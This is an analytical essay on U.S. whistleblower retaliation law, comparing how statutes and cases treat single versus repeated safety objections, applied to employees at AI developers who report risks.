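The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers most private workplaces, distinguishes between complaining about a danger and refusing to work in it. An employer may not punish a worker for filing "any complaint" related to the Act, so a single complaint is enough for protection. The Labor Department counts good-faith complaints made to the employer. Refusals are protected only under stricter conditions, set out in a regulation that the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

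A wire-mesh screen hung about 20 feet above the floor of Whirlpool's appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, to catch objects falling from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers climbed up to clear it. Several had fallen partly through the old mesh, and on 28 June 1974 one fell to his death. Whirlpool then made some repairs and forbade employees to step on the screen or its frame.

Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell still thought the screen was unsafe. On 7 July they told the maintenance superintendent, who let them point out the dangerous areas to their foreman. Two days later, dissatisfied with the response, they asked the plant safety director for the contact details of the local OSHA office. He told them to "stop and think" about what they were doing but gave them the details, and Deemer called OSHA that day. The next night, the foreman ordered both men to do their usual work on a section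 of the old screen. They refused, and the company sent them home, withheld six hours' pay and gave them written reprimands.

Under the regulation, a worker may refuse a task only if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to remove it through the usual enforcement channels. The worker must also, "where possible", have asked the employer to correct the danger, without success. Deemer and Cornwell had done so, and nobody asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the lower courts' finding that their refusal met the conditions. The Act doesn't mention such a right, so the justices had to decide whether the Secretary of Labor could create it.

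Whirlpool argued that Congress had rejected the idea in 1970, when it removed a "strike with pay" clause from the bill and refused to let Labor Department inspectors shut down plants. Justice Stewart, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that the regulation doesn't guarantee pay for the hours not worked or let workers close the plant. A worker who relies on it also risks lawful dismissal if a court later finds that he acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

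The history of the screen shows why the usual channels may not be enough. OSHA cited Whirlpool after the death and proposed a $600 penalty. A review commission took nearly five years to uphold the citation, then gave the company six more months to correct the problem.

Of the requirements in these laws, the one to seek a correction comes closest to demanding a sustained concern. It gives the employer a chance to fix the danger before the worker stops working. It applies only to workers who refuse work, not to those who only complain, and the words "where possible" excuse a worker who has no chance to ask. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* advises employees to ask for a correction or another task, to say that they won't do the work until the employer corrects the hazard, and to stay at the site until told to leave. An employee can do all of that in one conversation. The filing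 deadline is harder to meet than these conditions, because a retaliation complaint must reach OSHA within 30 days, compared with 180 under the ERA.

### Trains, trucks and aircraft

Railway law makes the same distinction and protects reports even more broadly. In *Monohon v. BNSF Railway Company* (2021), the Eighth Circuit held that a track inspector was protected for an objection the trial judge had thought unreasonable.

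Daniel Monohon inspected track in southern Iowa from a hy-rail, a pickup truck with extra steel wheels for running on rails. On a conference call on 4 September 2012, his manager reminded the inspectors to wear seat belts. Two hy-rails had run into trains that summer, killing one inspector and badly injuring another, and neither man had worn his belt. Monohon replied that the rule was unsafe because an inspector might have to jump out if a train came towards him.

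The next day, two managers found Monohon without his belt on. He said he had forgotten to refasten it, and he put it on. When one of them asked him to commit to wearing it in future, he repeated his worry about jumping out. BNSF dismissed him for not wearing the belt and for insubordination. Its hearing officer found that Monohon had turned a minor oversight into insubordination by discussing his objection to the rule, although a manager who was there testified that he had not been insubordinate.

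A jury awarded Monohon $500,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside because he thought Monohon's belief was not objectively reasonable. The Eighth Circuit restored the verdict. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects an employee for reporting a hazardous safety condition "in good faith", and the court read this to require only honesty. The next clause protects refusals to work only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, so Congress evidently knew how to require reasonableness. OSHA explains that a railway worker who refuses to work must also, where possible, have notified the employer of the hazard.

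The Eighth Circuit thought a refusal to work should be treated differently from a report because a refusal leaves the railway short of staff and disrupts the day's work, while a mistaken report does little harm. The railway can investigate or dismiss the report, as long as it doesn't punish the person who made it. The court took this argument from the Second Circuit's *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation, Inc.* (2021), decided six weeks earlier.

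Monohon had accepted that he had to wear the belt, and the Act would not have stopped BNSF from disciplining him for leaving it off, if that had been its real reason. BNSF confused reporting a danger with breaking a rule when it warned that an employee who disliked hard hats could go to court whenever the railway disciplined him for not wearing one.

BNSF also argued that he had described a hypothetical danger, not an existing condition. The court answered that the Act doesn't require an accident first, and that jurors could see a hazard in wearing a belt on a hy-rail. AI developers would probably make a similar argument about a model that has not yet harmed anyone. *Monohon* would help an evaluator who has seen the model do something dangerous in a test. It would help less with a model that hasn't been trained yet, because the hy-rails in that case were in daily use and several had already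 collided or nearly collided with trains.

An earlier Eighth Circuit case, *Kuduk v. BNSF* (2014), involved a single report, whereas Monohon had objected on two consecutive days. Kuduk used the railway's safety-reporting process to say that a handle for derailing cars was too heavy and could injure someone's back. BNSF investigated, decided the handle was safe and closed the matter. The court held that a jury could find the report protected, although there was no mention of anyone being hurt. Kuduk still lost because he couldn't show that the report had contributed to his dismissal.

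Requiring only an honest belief protects absurd complaints less in practice than in theory. An employee with a strange theory would still have to persuade a judge or jury that he really believed it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* notes that they may doubt the sincerity of a belief that seems unreasonable.

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects a truck driver who complains about a violation of a vehicle safety rule. In *Yellow Freight v. Martin* (1992), the Sixth Circuit held that the driver doesn't have to prove that the violation occurred. A driver who refuses to drive because he reasonably fears serious injury is protected only if he first asked the employer to correct the problem and couldn't get it corrected. The railway statute qualifies this condition with the words "where possible", but the trucking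 statute doesn't.

A trucker may also refuse to drive if that would break a safety rule, and in that case he doesn't need to have asked first. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2011) summarises the case of Bailey, who learned that new trailers at his employer, the chicken processor Koch Foods, had exceeded legal weight limits several times, including once when he was pulling one. The Board held that the Act protected a refusal based on a reasonable belief that driving would break the law. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reading in 2013 and required an actual violation, which makes refusing much riskier than complaining.

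The aviation statute, AIR21, protects employees who give their employer or the federal government information about an alleged violation of aviation safety law. An airline mechanic who reports one missed inspection is protected, but he may not be if he reports a danger that breaks no rule.

### How securities law dropped the nuclear test

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects "any lawful act" of providing information about misconduct to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates the laws against mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, or a federal law on shareholder fraud. The words "any lawful act", which also appear in the federal AI bill, seem to include a single email.

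In *Platone v. FLYi* (2006), however, the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board began to require that securities whistleblowers' reports relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the listed laws, the standard the Sixth Circuit had used in Sprague's nuclear case. The Fourth Circuit upheld the Board's decision in 2008, and Labor Department judges applied the standard. In a February 2011 case recorded in the department's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter*, the Board avoided deciding whether the standard was correct because the employee's disclosures had met it anyway.

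Three months later, the full U.S. Department of Labor Administrative Review Board abandoned the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Parexel tested drugs for manufacturers at a unit in Baltimore. The judge had dismissed the case without a hearing, so the Board took the employees' account as true.

On 15 March 2006, Theresa Neuschafer, a research nurse, noticed that the charts of four people in a drug trial didn't show when they had taken a cognitive test. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer told the trial's coordinator that staff were reporting false data, and the coordinator said it was "no big deal". Kathy Sylvester, a manager who had seen Neuschafer's exchange with the colleague, reported it the next day. In May she reported that the same colleague had falsified the times of blood samples. Their employer, Parexel, dismissed Sylvester in June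 for not being a team player, and Neuschafer in August because her personality didn't fit in.

The administrative law judge found that neither woman had engaged in protected activity, partly because their concerns didn't relate definitively and specifically to the listed laws. They had complained about clinical data, and the Act is about fraud. The Board sent both claims back. It didn't matter that Neuschafer had raised one incident on one day, while Sylvester had raised a second problem two months after her first.

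The Board relied on the text of Sarbanes-Oxley, which already requires a reasonable belief. The nuclear statute's catch-all clause has no such wording, and courts had devised the phrase "definitively and specifically" to limit its scope. Sarbanes-Oxley's list of violations already limits its scope.

Two further rulings in *Sylvester* make it easier for one message to qualify. An employee may report a violation that hasn't happened yet, if the facts she knows give her reason to think it is likely. She also doesn't have to explain to her employer why her belief is reasonable. The Board cited a case in which disclosures were sufficient because the people who received them understood how serious they were. An engineer who writes "we can't tell regulators this model passed" to a manager who knows the test results may therefore have said enough, even though a stranger wouldn't understand the message.

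An article in the National Law Review listed the end of the old test among the Board's main holdings and described the decision as a sign that the Labor Department was becoming stricter with employers. O'Brien and Keating, two lawyers who advise employers, wrote in *New SOX Decision Expands Scope of Protection to General Complaints* that employees could now win protection "simply by making general complaints". That overstates the change, since an employee must still reasonably believe that the conduct breaks one of the listed laws.

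Several federal appeals courts followed the Board, including the Third Circuit in *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013), a case about an accountant who had questioned how his company recorded the cost of lavish staff events. The Second Circuit dropped the phrase in *Nielsen v. AECOM* (2014). The Sixth Circuit, which had introduced the phrase in nuclear law, rejected it for Sarbanes-Oxley in *Rhinehimer v. U.S. Bancorp* (2015). Some of these judges gave weight to the Board's expertise, which courts may now do less readily, but the argument from the text doesn't depend on deference.

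*Nielsen* also shows that an easier test may do little to protect people who raise safety concerns. Nielsen, a fire safety manager, complained that a colleague was approving fire safety designs without properly reviewing them. The Second Circuit ruled against him because he could not reasonably have believed that this was shareholder fraud. An AI employee who reports a skipped safety test could lose for the same reason, unless she can connect the skipped test to a false statement to investors.

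### What civil servants may disclose

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most employees of the federal executive branch. *An Overview of Whistleblower Protections*, by Dinoso and Jencka, lists the subjects of protected disclosures: violations of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. It also notes that employees commonly report to managers, co-workers, Congress and even the media. The Act protects "any disclosure" that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of such wrongdoing or danger. An earlier law had said "a disclosure", and Congress deliberately chose the broader word.

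The Federal Circuit, which then heard nearly all appeals under the Whistleblower Protection Act, read it narrowly. In *Meuwissen v. Department of the Interior* (2000), it held that an employee doesn't "disclose" something already publicly known. In *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management* (2001), it excluded complaints made to the wrongdoer, reasoning that he already knows about his own conduct. Congress overrode both limits in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. A disclosure now keeps its protection even if it repeats information someone had already disclosed, is made to a person involved in the wrongdoing, or isn't in writing.

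In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a California appeals court followed the federal decisions and held that reporting publicly known facts was not a disclosure. The California Supreme Court disapproved that ruling in *Kolla's*, the 2023 case of the unpaid bartender. Workers often complain to the person responsible, who may already know about the problem, so a law that protected only reports of new information would leave them unprotected in the most ordinary cases.

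Congress and the California court both rejected the rule that a disclosure must be new to be protected. Combining that rule with a requirement that concerns be sustained could leave an employee with no protected report, because her first report would be too isolated and her later ones would repeat what the employer already knew.

The 2012 Act also excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions from its definition of "disclosure", unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. It therefore protects an employee who says that a lawful policy will hurt people, but not one who merely disagrees with the policy.

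Two Federal Circuit cases from before 2012 illustrate the difference. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), an education officer criticised new quality standards for college courses on military bases as too burdensome. The court held that a lawful policy is gross mismanagement only if the error is so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. In *Chambers*, the case that defined a substantial and specific danger, the court declined to apply this strict test to a report of danger. Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, had told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and a busy parkway less safe. The government dismissed her, and in 2011 the board that hears civil servants' appeals ordered it to reinstate her.

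Asking whether an employee is reporting a danger or criticising a management choice addresses the worry behind *Sanders* better than asking whether she has disagreed only once. An engineer who says that three days of testing is bad planning is criticising a lawful management choice, but if she says that three days is too short to find out whether the model helps people make a pathogen, she is reporting a danger, even though the schedule is also a policy decision.

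### One incident, three complaints

In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against an employee, Shirley Breeden, because the conduct she complained about was an "isolated incident". Employers sometimes cite the case to argue that one complaint isn't enough, but Breeden had complained about the incident three times.

Breeden worked for a Nevada school district. In October 1994, she met her male supervisor and another male employee to review job applicants. One applicant's file quoted a crude sexual remark he had once made to a co-worker. The supervisor read it aloud, looked at Breeden and said he didn't know what it meant. The other employee said he would tell him later, and both men chuckled. Breeden complained to that employee and to two assistant superintendents. She claimed that the district punished her for complaining.

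Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to punish an employee for opposing practices that the Act makes unlawful. Lower courts had also protected employees who reasonably but wrongly believed a practice was unlawful. In Clark County School District v. Breeden (2001), the Supreme Court didn't decide whether this was right. Shirley Breeden had complained after her supervisor read aloud a sexually explicit remark from a job applicant's file and he and another employee chuckled. The Court thought no reasonable person could have believed that this single incident broke the law, because sexual harassment violates Title VII only if it is severe or pervasive enough to change the conditions of employment, and reviewing the file was part of Breeden's job.

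Repetition, then, can be part of what makes conduct harassment, but a single event may reveal a safety hazard. One bad weld can be dangerous, and one test in which a model gives working instructions for a weapon may show that its safeguards have failed. *Breeden* is closer to Sprague's complaint about one late spraying than to either of these examples.

Even in harassment law, a strict reading of *Breeden* leaves people who complain early unprotected. In *Jordan v. Alternative Resources* (2006), the Fourth Circuit refused to protect a man who had reported a colleague's racist outburst, reasoning that one outburst could not reasonably suggest that a hostile workplace was developing. The full court overruled that decision in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau* (2015), the case of a waitress who had complained after a manager twice called her the same racial slur. The judges recognised that if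 employees had to wait for more abuse before reporting it, the employer would hear too late to prevent it.

### Limits used instead of repetition

The table separates complaints from refusals where the law treats them differently.

| Statute | Is one act enough? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Reorganization Act | Yes | Link to an identifiable safety problem; reasonable belief |
| National Labor Relations Act | Yes, if the employee invokes a right in a union contract; otherwise the act usually needs a link to group action | Honest and reasonable belief; contract terms; no abusive conduct |
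| Occupational Safety and Health Act: complaint | Yes | Good faith; workplace safety or health |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act: refusal | Only after asking for a correction, where possible | Real danger of death or serious injury; no time for normal enforcement |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act: report | Yes | Honest belief in a hazardous condition |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act: refusal | Only after notifying the employer, where possible | Imminent danger; no reasonable alternative |
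| Surface Transportation Assistance Act: complaint | Yes | Must relate to a violation of a vehicle safety or security rule |
| Surface Transportation Assistance Act: refusal from fear of injury | Only after seeking a correction | Reasonable fear of serious injury |
| AIR21 (aviation) | Yes | Must relate to an alleged violation of aviation safety law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes | Reasonable belief in a listed violation; listed recipient |
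| Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Listed wrongdoing or danger; no protection for mere policy disagreement |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | Reasonable cause to believe that a law was broken; listed recipient |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Yes | Reasonable belief that the conduct was unlawful, which one minor incident rarely supports |

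## Objections that are part of the job or rudely made

Even when the content of a concern qualifies for protection, an employer can argue that the employee was only doing her job and so was not whistleblowing. It can also argue that it dismissed her for being disruptive, regardless of what she was complaining about.

If the first argument succeeds, the employees most likely to find a danger could lose protection. Red-teamers attack a model to see what harm a user could do with it, evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, and safety researchers study how it fails. Any of them may file an objection every week, because the company pays them to. Lawyers use the term "duty speech" for concerns that employees raise as part of their ordinary work.

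### Inspectors who were paid to find faults

Several of the early nuclear cases involved employees like these. Robert Mackowiak, an inspector, had to red-tag any badly installed part and file a report, and work could not resume until the company's engineers had dealt with it. His employer argued that if the Act protected such reports, companies would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors who met the technical requirements of the job. The Ninth Circuit answered that the Act only stops companies from dismissing inspectors "because they do their jobs too well".

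James Wells, the inspector in the Tenth Circuit's *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985), checked equipment before workers installed it at the Wolf Creek nuclear plant. On 20 June 1983 he reported safety problems, and the same day his superiors told him he was dismissed because he couldn't get along with his co-workers. He replied that the real reason was his reports, and after a short discussion they gave him a second chance. In early August he filed another report. His supervisor then told him that a background check had failed to confirm some of his qualifications, and gave him 48 hours to document them. Wells produced the papers within two weeks, but by then the company had dismissed him, and it refused to take him back. The company had also had trouble checking the backgrounds of other employees in similar jobs, but had kept them.

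The court upheld an order to reinstate Wells with back pay. It compared inspection programmes like his to the "eyes and ears" of the NRC because inspectors, unlike federal staff, are always on site. Three justices dissented when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the decision (*Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock*, 1986), so the inspectors' position was less secure then than after Congress amended the Act in 1992.

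Both courts relied partly on the NRC rules about inspectors' independence. American AI evaluators have no equivalent federal rule, so a developer could argue that the inspector cases don't apply to them. But the Act also protected Nichols, a carpenter, and paragraph (A) isn't limited to inspectors. The NRC rules gave the courts an additional reason to protect inspectors. Nothing in the decisions suggests that an employee loses protection because reporting is her job.

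### When doing the job counts against the employee

Other areas of American law have given employees less protection. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), Los Angeles prosecutor Richard Ceballos had written a memo saying that a search warrant affidavit contained serious misrepresentations. He claimed that his superiors punished him for it, partly by denying him a promotion. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he had written it as part of his official duties, not as a citizen. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought it perverse to give employees a reason to go public before talking to their superiors.

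*Garcetti* interprets the Constitution, which restrains government employers but not private companies. The majority pointed to whistleblower statutes as a separate source of protection. But courts have applied similar reasoning against private employees. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), the Tenth Circuit, which had protected Wells eleven years earlier, ruled against a personnel director who had warned her company that it might be violating overtime law. The court reasoned that her job was to keep the company within the law, and that she had never stepped outside that role to take a position against her employer.

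A rule that excludes objections made as part of the job amounts to a sustained-concern requirement for safety staff alone. An evaluator's first report is part of her job, so she is protected only if she does something more, such as taking the concern to someone above her manager. An engineer with no safety duties could be protected the first time she raises a concern.

Congress protects federal civil servants who report wrongdoing as part of their job, but it makes some of them prove more than other whistleblowers. The Federal Circuit held in 1998 that the Whistleblower Protection Act didn't cover reports made in the normal course of an employee's duties. In 2012 Congress brought those reports back under the Act but required the employee to show that the agency acted in reprisal for the report. Other civil servants need only show that their disclosure was a contributing factor. In 2017 Congress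 limited the extra burden to employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing. AI evaluators fit that description as well as almost any private employees, so copying the civil service rule into an AI statute would make claims hardest for the people with the most to report.

Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend the opposite in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators. They want AI statutes to protect duty speech expressly and "without heightened scrutiny", because employers may otherwise argue that red-teamers and evaluators were merely doing their jobs. California's section 1102.5 already protects duty speech. SB 53 has no such wording, but it covers only staff with risk duties, and nearly everything they report about risk is duty speech. If a court excluded duty speech from SB 53, the law's ban on retaliation would cover almost none of their reports.

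The civil service rule does address a real difficulty. An evaluator who files a report every Friday will always have filed one shortly before a bad performance review, so the timing is weak evidence that the report caused it. Another of Ganz and Koch's proposals would make this worse. It would presume that any adverse action within 90 days of protected activity is retaliation, and an evaluator who reports weekly would always be within the 90 days. Drafters could solve this by fully protecting routine reports but excluding them from the presumption. The evaluator would then have to offer some evidence that a particular report had angered someone, which is a much lighter burden than the one in the civil service rule.

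### Whom a pattern requirement would favour

A statute that protected only employees who had raised several concerns would favor people with certain jobs. Evaluators, who are told to look for problems, would qualify within a few weeks of starting work. An engineer who objected once to a three-day testing window would not, although speaking up may have taken her more courage, since she has no instructions to look for problems and nobody will praise her for finding one.

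A drafter could try to avoid this by requiring the employee to raise the same issue more than once. Evaluators would then lose their advantage, because most of their reports concern different problems. An evaluator might report fifty findings in a year, each only once, because her job requires her to move on to the next test. If the company dismissed her over one of them, she would have no protection unless she had raised it again. Pressing a point after managers have answered it is also the behaviour that employers most often call disruptive.

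### Three employees who lost over their conduct

In 1983, William Dunham was inspecting protective coatings at Comanche Peak in Texas for Brown & Root, the contractor that had fired Charles Atchison there the year before. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Dunham v. Brock* (1986), he told the NRC in January that his supervisor was intimidating inspectors and restricting their reports. He complained to management in June, and the company eventually replaced the supervisor. Dunham thought the harassment continued. He said so on 18 August and again on 24 August, at a meeting where two engineers had come to explain technical changes. Management's representative found him disruptive and obnoxious, and one of the engineers agreed.

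Managers considered a three-day suspension but settled on a counselling session. In a report they handed Dunham on 26 August, they gave "attitude" as the subject and threatened to discipline him if he behaved that way again. He swore, said he would not change, and told the personnel manager more than once that he might as well walk him to the gate. The manager left the room, came back and dismissed him for insubordination, and Dunham wrote an obscenity in the space for his signature.

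The administrative law judge found that Dunham's complaints were protected and that the company had called the counselling session to silence them. He still ruled for the company, because he thought that it hadn't planned the dismissal and that Dunham's behaviour in the session was the real reason for it. The Fifth Circuit affirmed. It accepted that swearing and refusing to change might not have justified dismissal when the counselling had an improper motive, but it found the dismissal justified because Dunham had also repeatedly invited the company to dismiss him.

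The evidence that the company had not planned the dismissal was disputed. According to a decision in the NRC's files, the Labor Department's investigators had initially concluded that Dunham was due for termination before the session began. The court also applied an earlier version of the law, which did not require employers to prove their defence by clear and convincing evidence. The result might be different today, but employees can still learn from Dunham's response to his warning, which weakened his position. A warning given for an illegal reason can support a claim of its own, as it did for Mackowiak.

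The second case, *Lockert v. Department of Labor* (1989), concerned obedience. Lockert was a quality control inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. His employer said it dismissed him for twice leaving his work area without permission, once to look up industry codes. According to the Department of Labor's digest, the Secretary ruled that an employer may require permission for such research because it needs enough inspectors in each area. The Ninth Circuit agreed that employees cannot choose exactly how they look for information. Siler later cited the case, noting that Lockert had not shown that the company treated him worse than others or that his complaints were unusually numerous or serious.

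AI employees could easily make the same mistake. A researcher who suspects a team has dropped failed runs from an evaluation may want to open its private files or repeat the test on computers she has no permission to use. The law may protect her report but not the unauthorized search or test. In a 1998 case in the digest, an administrative law judge upheld a five-day suspension for an employee who had read a co-worker's email, even though the co-worker had not secured her files and no written rule forbade it.

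James Speegle's case took ten years. He was a painter and foreman for Stone & Webster at Browns Ferry, the Alabama plant where Douglas Harrison had earlier complained about the fire watch. In 2004 the company planned to certify apprentices to do painting work that experienced painters had done. Speegle and others objected, partly because they thought it unsafe and partly because experienced painters would lose their jobs. When managers announced at a meeting that they had approved the plan, Speegle told the general foreman, in front of his crew, that management could shove it. He also testified that he may have thanked the foreman for giving his crew's jobs away. The company suspended him and then dismissed him for insubordination.

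An administrative law judge ruled for Stone & Webster. The Administrative Review Board disagreed. According to the opening of a court opinion published by Leagle, it found that the company had given shifting and pretextual explanations. In 2012 the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back, and a second judge also ruled for the company. The Board told the second judge to reconsider in April 2014, then in December 2014 accepted his conclusion that the company had proved its defence.

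The Board called this "not a strong case" for the employer, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's summary. It relied on the judge's findings that Speegle had spoken as a leader in front of his crew, that a supervisor took him to mean that he would not comply, and that management had made clear its decision was final. It also relied on the fact that his outburst mentioned jobs and not safety. That last reason is open to criticism, because Speegle had been raising safety objections to the same plan. If the Board had read the outburst together with those objections, as Judge Cudahy read Harrison's speech to his crew, it might have seen one continuing protest. Unlike Harrison, however, Speegle did not repeat his safety complaint when he spoke in front of his crew, according to the judge.

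Speegle may have been right about the paint. Smith's *TVA Contractor Fired Browns Ferry Worker for Raising Concerns About Nuclear Safety* reports that the plant's operator later made Stone & Webster redo the coatings work at its own expense. This did not help Speegle's case, because the last dispute was about why the company had fired him.

### Persistence or insubordination

Dunham's persistence both helped and hurt him. The judge thought managers probably suspected he was the NRC's source, because he had made similar complaints to them so actively and so often. Such a history helps show that an employer knew about protected activity. But the same complaints led to the report about his attitude. Lockert, by contrast, was worse off because he could not show that he had complained unusually often.

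A law that required a sustained concern would make this problem much worse. Suppose the engineer objects to the testing window, and her manager tells her that the decision is final. If she stops there, she has no protection because she has objected only once. If she objects again, she may gain protection, but she would risk dismissal to get it, because the company can say that she refused to accept a decision, which is close to what Stone & Webster said about Speegle. If one objection is enough, she can stop after the first and still be protected.

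Employers need to be able to end an argument. Except where the law protects a refusal to work, it is useful to distinguish an employee who still disagrees with a decision from one who won't carry it out. Daniel Monohon, the railway inspector, kept his objection to the seat belt rule but accepted that he had to follow it. Speegle's supervisor, by contrast, understood Speegle to be refusing to carry out the decision. An employee who writes that she still thinks three days is too short for testing, but runs the best tests she can in that time, gives her employer little reason to call her insubordinate.

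### How to separate content from manner

An adjudicator can start by asking what the employee said or did in each incident the employer cites. Neither the judge nor the Secretary of Labor had done this for Mackowiak, so the Ninth Circuit sent his case back without deciding whether he would win. His manager, when asked for examples of his bad attitude, had cited a memo in which Mackowiak accused staff of falsifying records. The NRC later found a problem on the same subject, and the court thought the memo was probably a legitimate part of his work. But Mackowiak had also red-tagged a tool store without authority when its attendant left for half an hour, and the court thought this was probably not protected. An evaluator at an AI developer who reports that a colleague altered test results is doing what Mackowiak did in the memo. If she blocks a release she has no authority to stop, her conduct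 is closer to his red-tagging of the tool store.

Some complaints can't be made without harsh words. In a 2001 case from the digest, a nuclear worker named Smalls was abrasive and often accused others of lying. His complaint was that they were lying to cover something up, so an administrative law judge decided that the accusations were part of his whistleblowing and that the employer could not prove it would have marked him down if he hadn't blown the whistle. In *Williams v. Mason & Hanger*, the Administrative Review Board asked whether a worker's misconduct was "indefensible" in the circumstances. It denied that colleagues' pride in their work could excuse their hostility to people who questioned its safety. It also held that the workers could not lose their protection just for going around the chain of command.

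Sprague lost because Siler saw no protected complaint in what he had said. Siler therefore didn't need to decide whether Sprague had screamed at the radiation workers for an hour, as his supervisor said, or had kept his temper, as Sprague said. Pogue had often been disrespectful too, but had the seven safety reports to point to, and won.

It also matters how the employer treated other people who behaved the same way. Wells benefited from this comparison because the company had kept employees whose qualifications it also couldn't confirm. In a labour law case described by the law firm Fisher Phillips, a federal appeals court protected an employee who had protested in vulgar terms, because his employer had tolerated vulgarity before. The comparison fails if the judge defines the behaviour so narrowly that almost no employee has a match. In Speegle's case, the judge found nobody to compare him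 with because no one else had made such an outburst as a leader at such a meeting.

Finally, the adjudicator has to decide whether the employer would have acted anyway. According to The Employment Law Group, a law firm that writes about whistleblower cases, the Board's April 2014 ruling in Speegle requires an employer to prove that it would have dismissed the employee, not just that it could have. The judge must imagine the events without the protected complaints and the facts connected to them, including any anger they caused. Evidence can include the employee's work record, the company's written policies, the time between the misconduct and the punishment, and whether the punishment was proportionate. Mackowiak's manager, for example, wrote him a strong letter of recommendation after the company laid him off for his attitude.

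Suppose the engineer calls the testing schedule "reckless garbage" in a team channel, and the company fires her for incivility. The judge should ask how the company would have treated a colleague with the same record who used those words about a new seating plan. If it would only have reminded the colleague to be polite, the company has not shown that it fired the engineer for rudeness.

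## What each threshold costs employees and firms

Whether the law protects a single objection or requires a pattern, an employer can still discipline someone for rudeness or disobedience, so the choice depends on other costs. Protecting a single objection gives more employees a claim, including some who don't deserve to win, while requiring a pattern denies a claim to some employees whose warnings were right. No good figures exist for the size of either group, but two calculations with invented numbers help show what it depends on.

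### If one objection is enough

The main advantage of a single-objection rule is that it protects an employee when she first objects. She doesn't have to work out how many more messages she needs to send to qualify, or keep arguing with a manager who has already answered. The employer may benefit too, because employees who feel safe are likely to speak earlier, when it is still easy to change a test plan or a release date.

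If a single objection qualifies for protection, more employees could bring claims. Staff at an AI developer discuss risks in chat channels and code reviews every day, so many dismissed employees could find an old message in which they criticised a safety decision. Most of these claims would probably fail, but the company would still have to collect records, prepare managers as witnesses and pay lawyers. Some companies would settle weak claims because settling costs less than defending them.

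Employees who expect to lose their jobs also have a reason to object defensively. An engineer with two bad reviews might write to her manager about inadequate testing mainly so that she can later call her dismissal retaliation. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity that vests on a schedule. They use these figures to argue for better remedies, but the prospect of losing that much equity might also lead someone facing dismissal just before a vesting date to look for a legal claim.

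A rule that protects only sustained concerns would do little to stop an employee who objects just to protect herself from dismissal. Someone building a case can send three emails as easily as one, and is more likely than a sincere colleague to know that the law requires three. The reasonable-belief test deals better with such objections, as does the defence for employers who had already decided on the dismissal. Performance reviews written before she objected would be good evidence of the employer's reasons.

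Managers may also become too cautious. One who wants to dismiss a poor performer may put it off because she raised a safety issue last month, and her colleagues then have to keep correcting her work. On a safety team, that delay is dangerous. Other managers will ask lawyers to review ordinary decisions about transfers and bonuses. Managers would also need to keep good records because, according to Gitau and colleagues, the federal AI bill would give employees at least six years after the retaliation to bring a claim. But some of this caution is desirable, because a manager who has to write down his reasons before he dismisses a critic may notice that they are weak.

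### If the law requires a pattern

A pattern rule would reduce most of these burdens. Passing remarks would not create legal rights, and a manager could deal with a first complaint informally. The rule is also a somewhat reasonable way to filter complaints, since an employee who raises a concern again after hearing the company's answer probably cares about it.

A company can fix a problem just as quickly when the law protects the employee who reported it, because the law only stops the company from punishing her. This weakens the argument, which supporters could make, that the rule gives the employer time to fix the problem. The need for that time is a good reason to make employees wait before they go to the press or, as in New York, to a public body, but it doesn't justify leaving them unprotected while they wait.

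If the law protects only sustained concerns, an employee's first warning has no protection, however specific it is, and a manager has a motive to dismiss the employee before they can raise the concern again. The rule works especially badly just before a launch. Suppose an engineer learns on Tuesday that her company will release a model on Friday. To gain protection before the release, she has to make all her objections within three days, and her manager may call that insubordination. If she spaces them out, the model will be public before the law protects her.

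Protecting internal objections only when they form a pattern might also push reports outside the company. An employee who wanted immediate protection would do better to write to a regulator than to the manager who could fix the problem fastest. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring repeated external reports too, but it would be odd to make an employee warn the Attorney General repeatedly before the law protects her.

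### An employee who needs three objections

A hypothetical law protects employees only once they have objected three times. A thousand employees each raise a first objection. Each of the first two objections carries a 10% risk that a manager punishes the employee for it, and 60% of those who escape punishment object again. All these numbers are invented.

| Objection | Employees who make it | Punished for it, with no remedy | Not punished, but stop there |
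|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 100 | 360 |
| Second | 540 | 54 | 194 |
| Third | 292 | None: the law now protects them | Not counted |

About 29% of the employees reach the third objection, and managers punish about 15% before the law protects them. If one objection were enough, all 154 punished employees could bring a claim, provided their objections met the law's other conditions. The remaining 55% stop after one or two objections. A manager could still dismiss them later for what they said, and they would have no remedy either, so the 15% understates how many employees the rule leaves unprotected.

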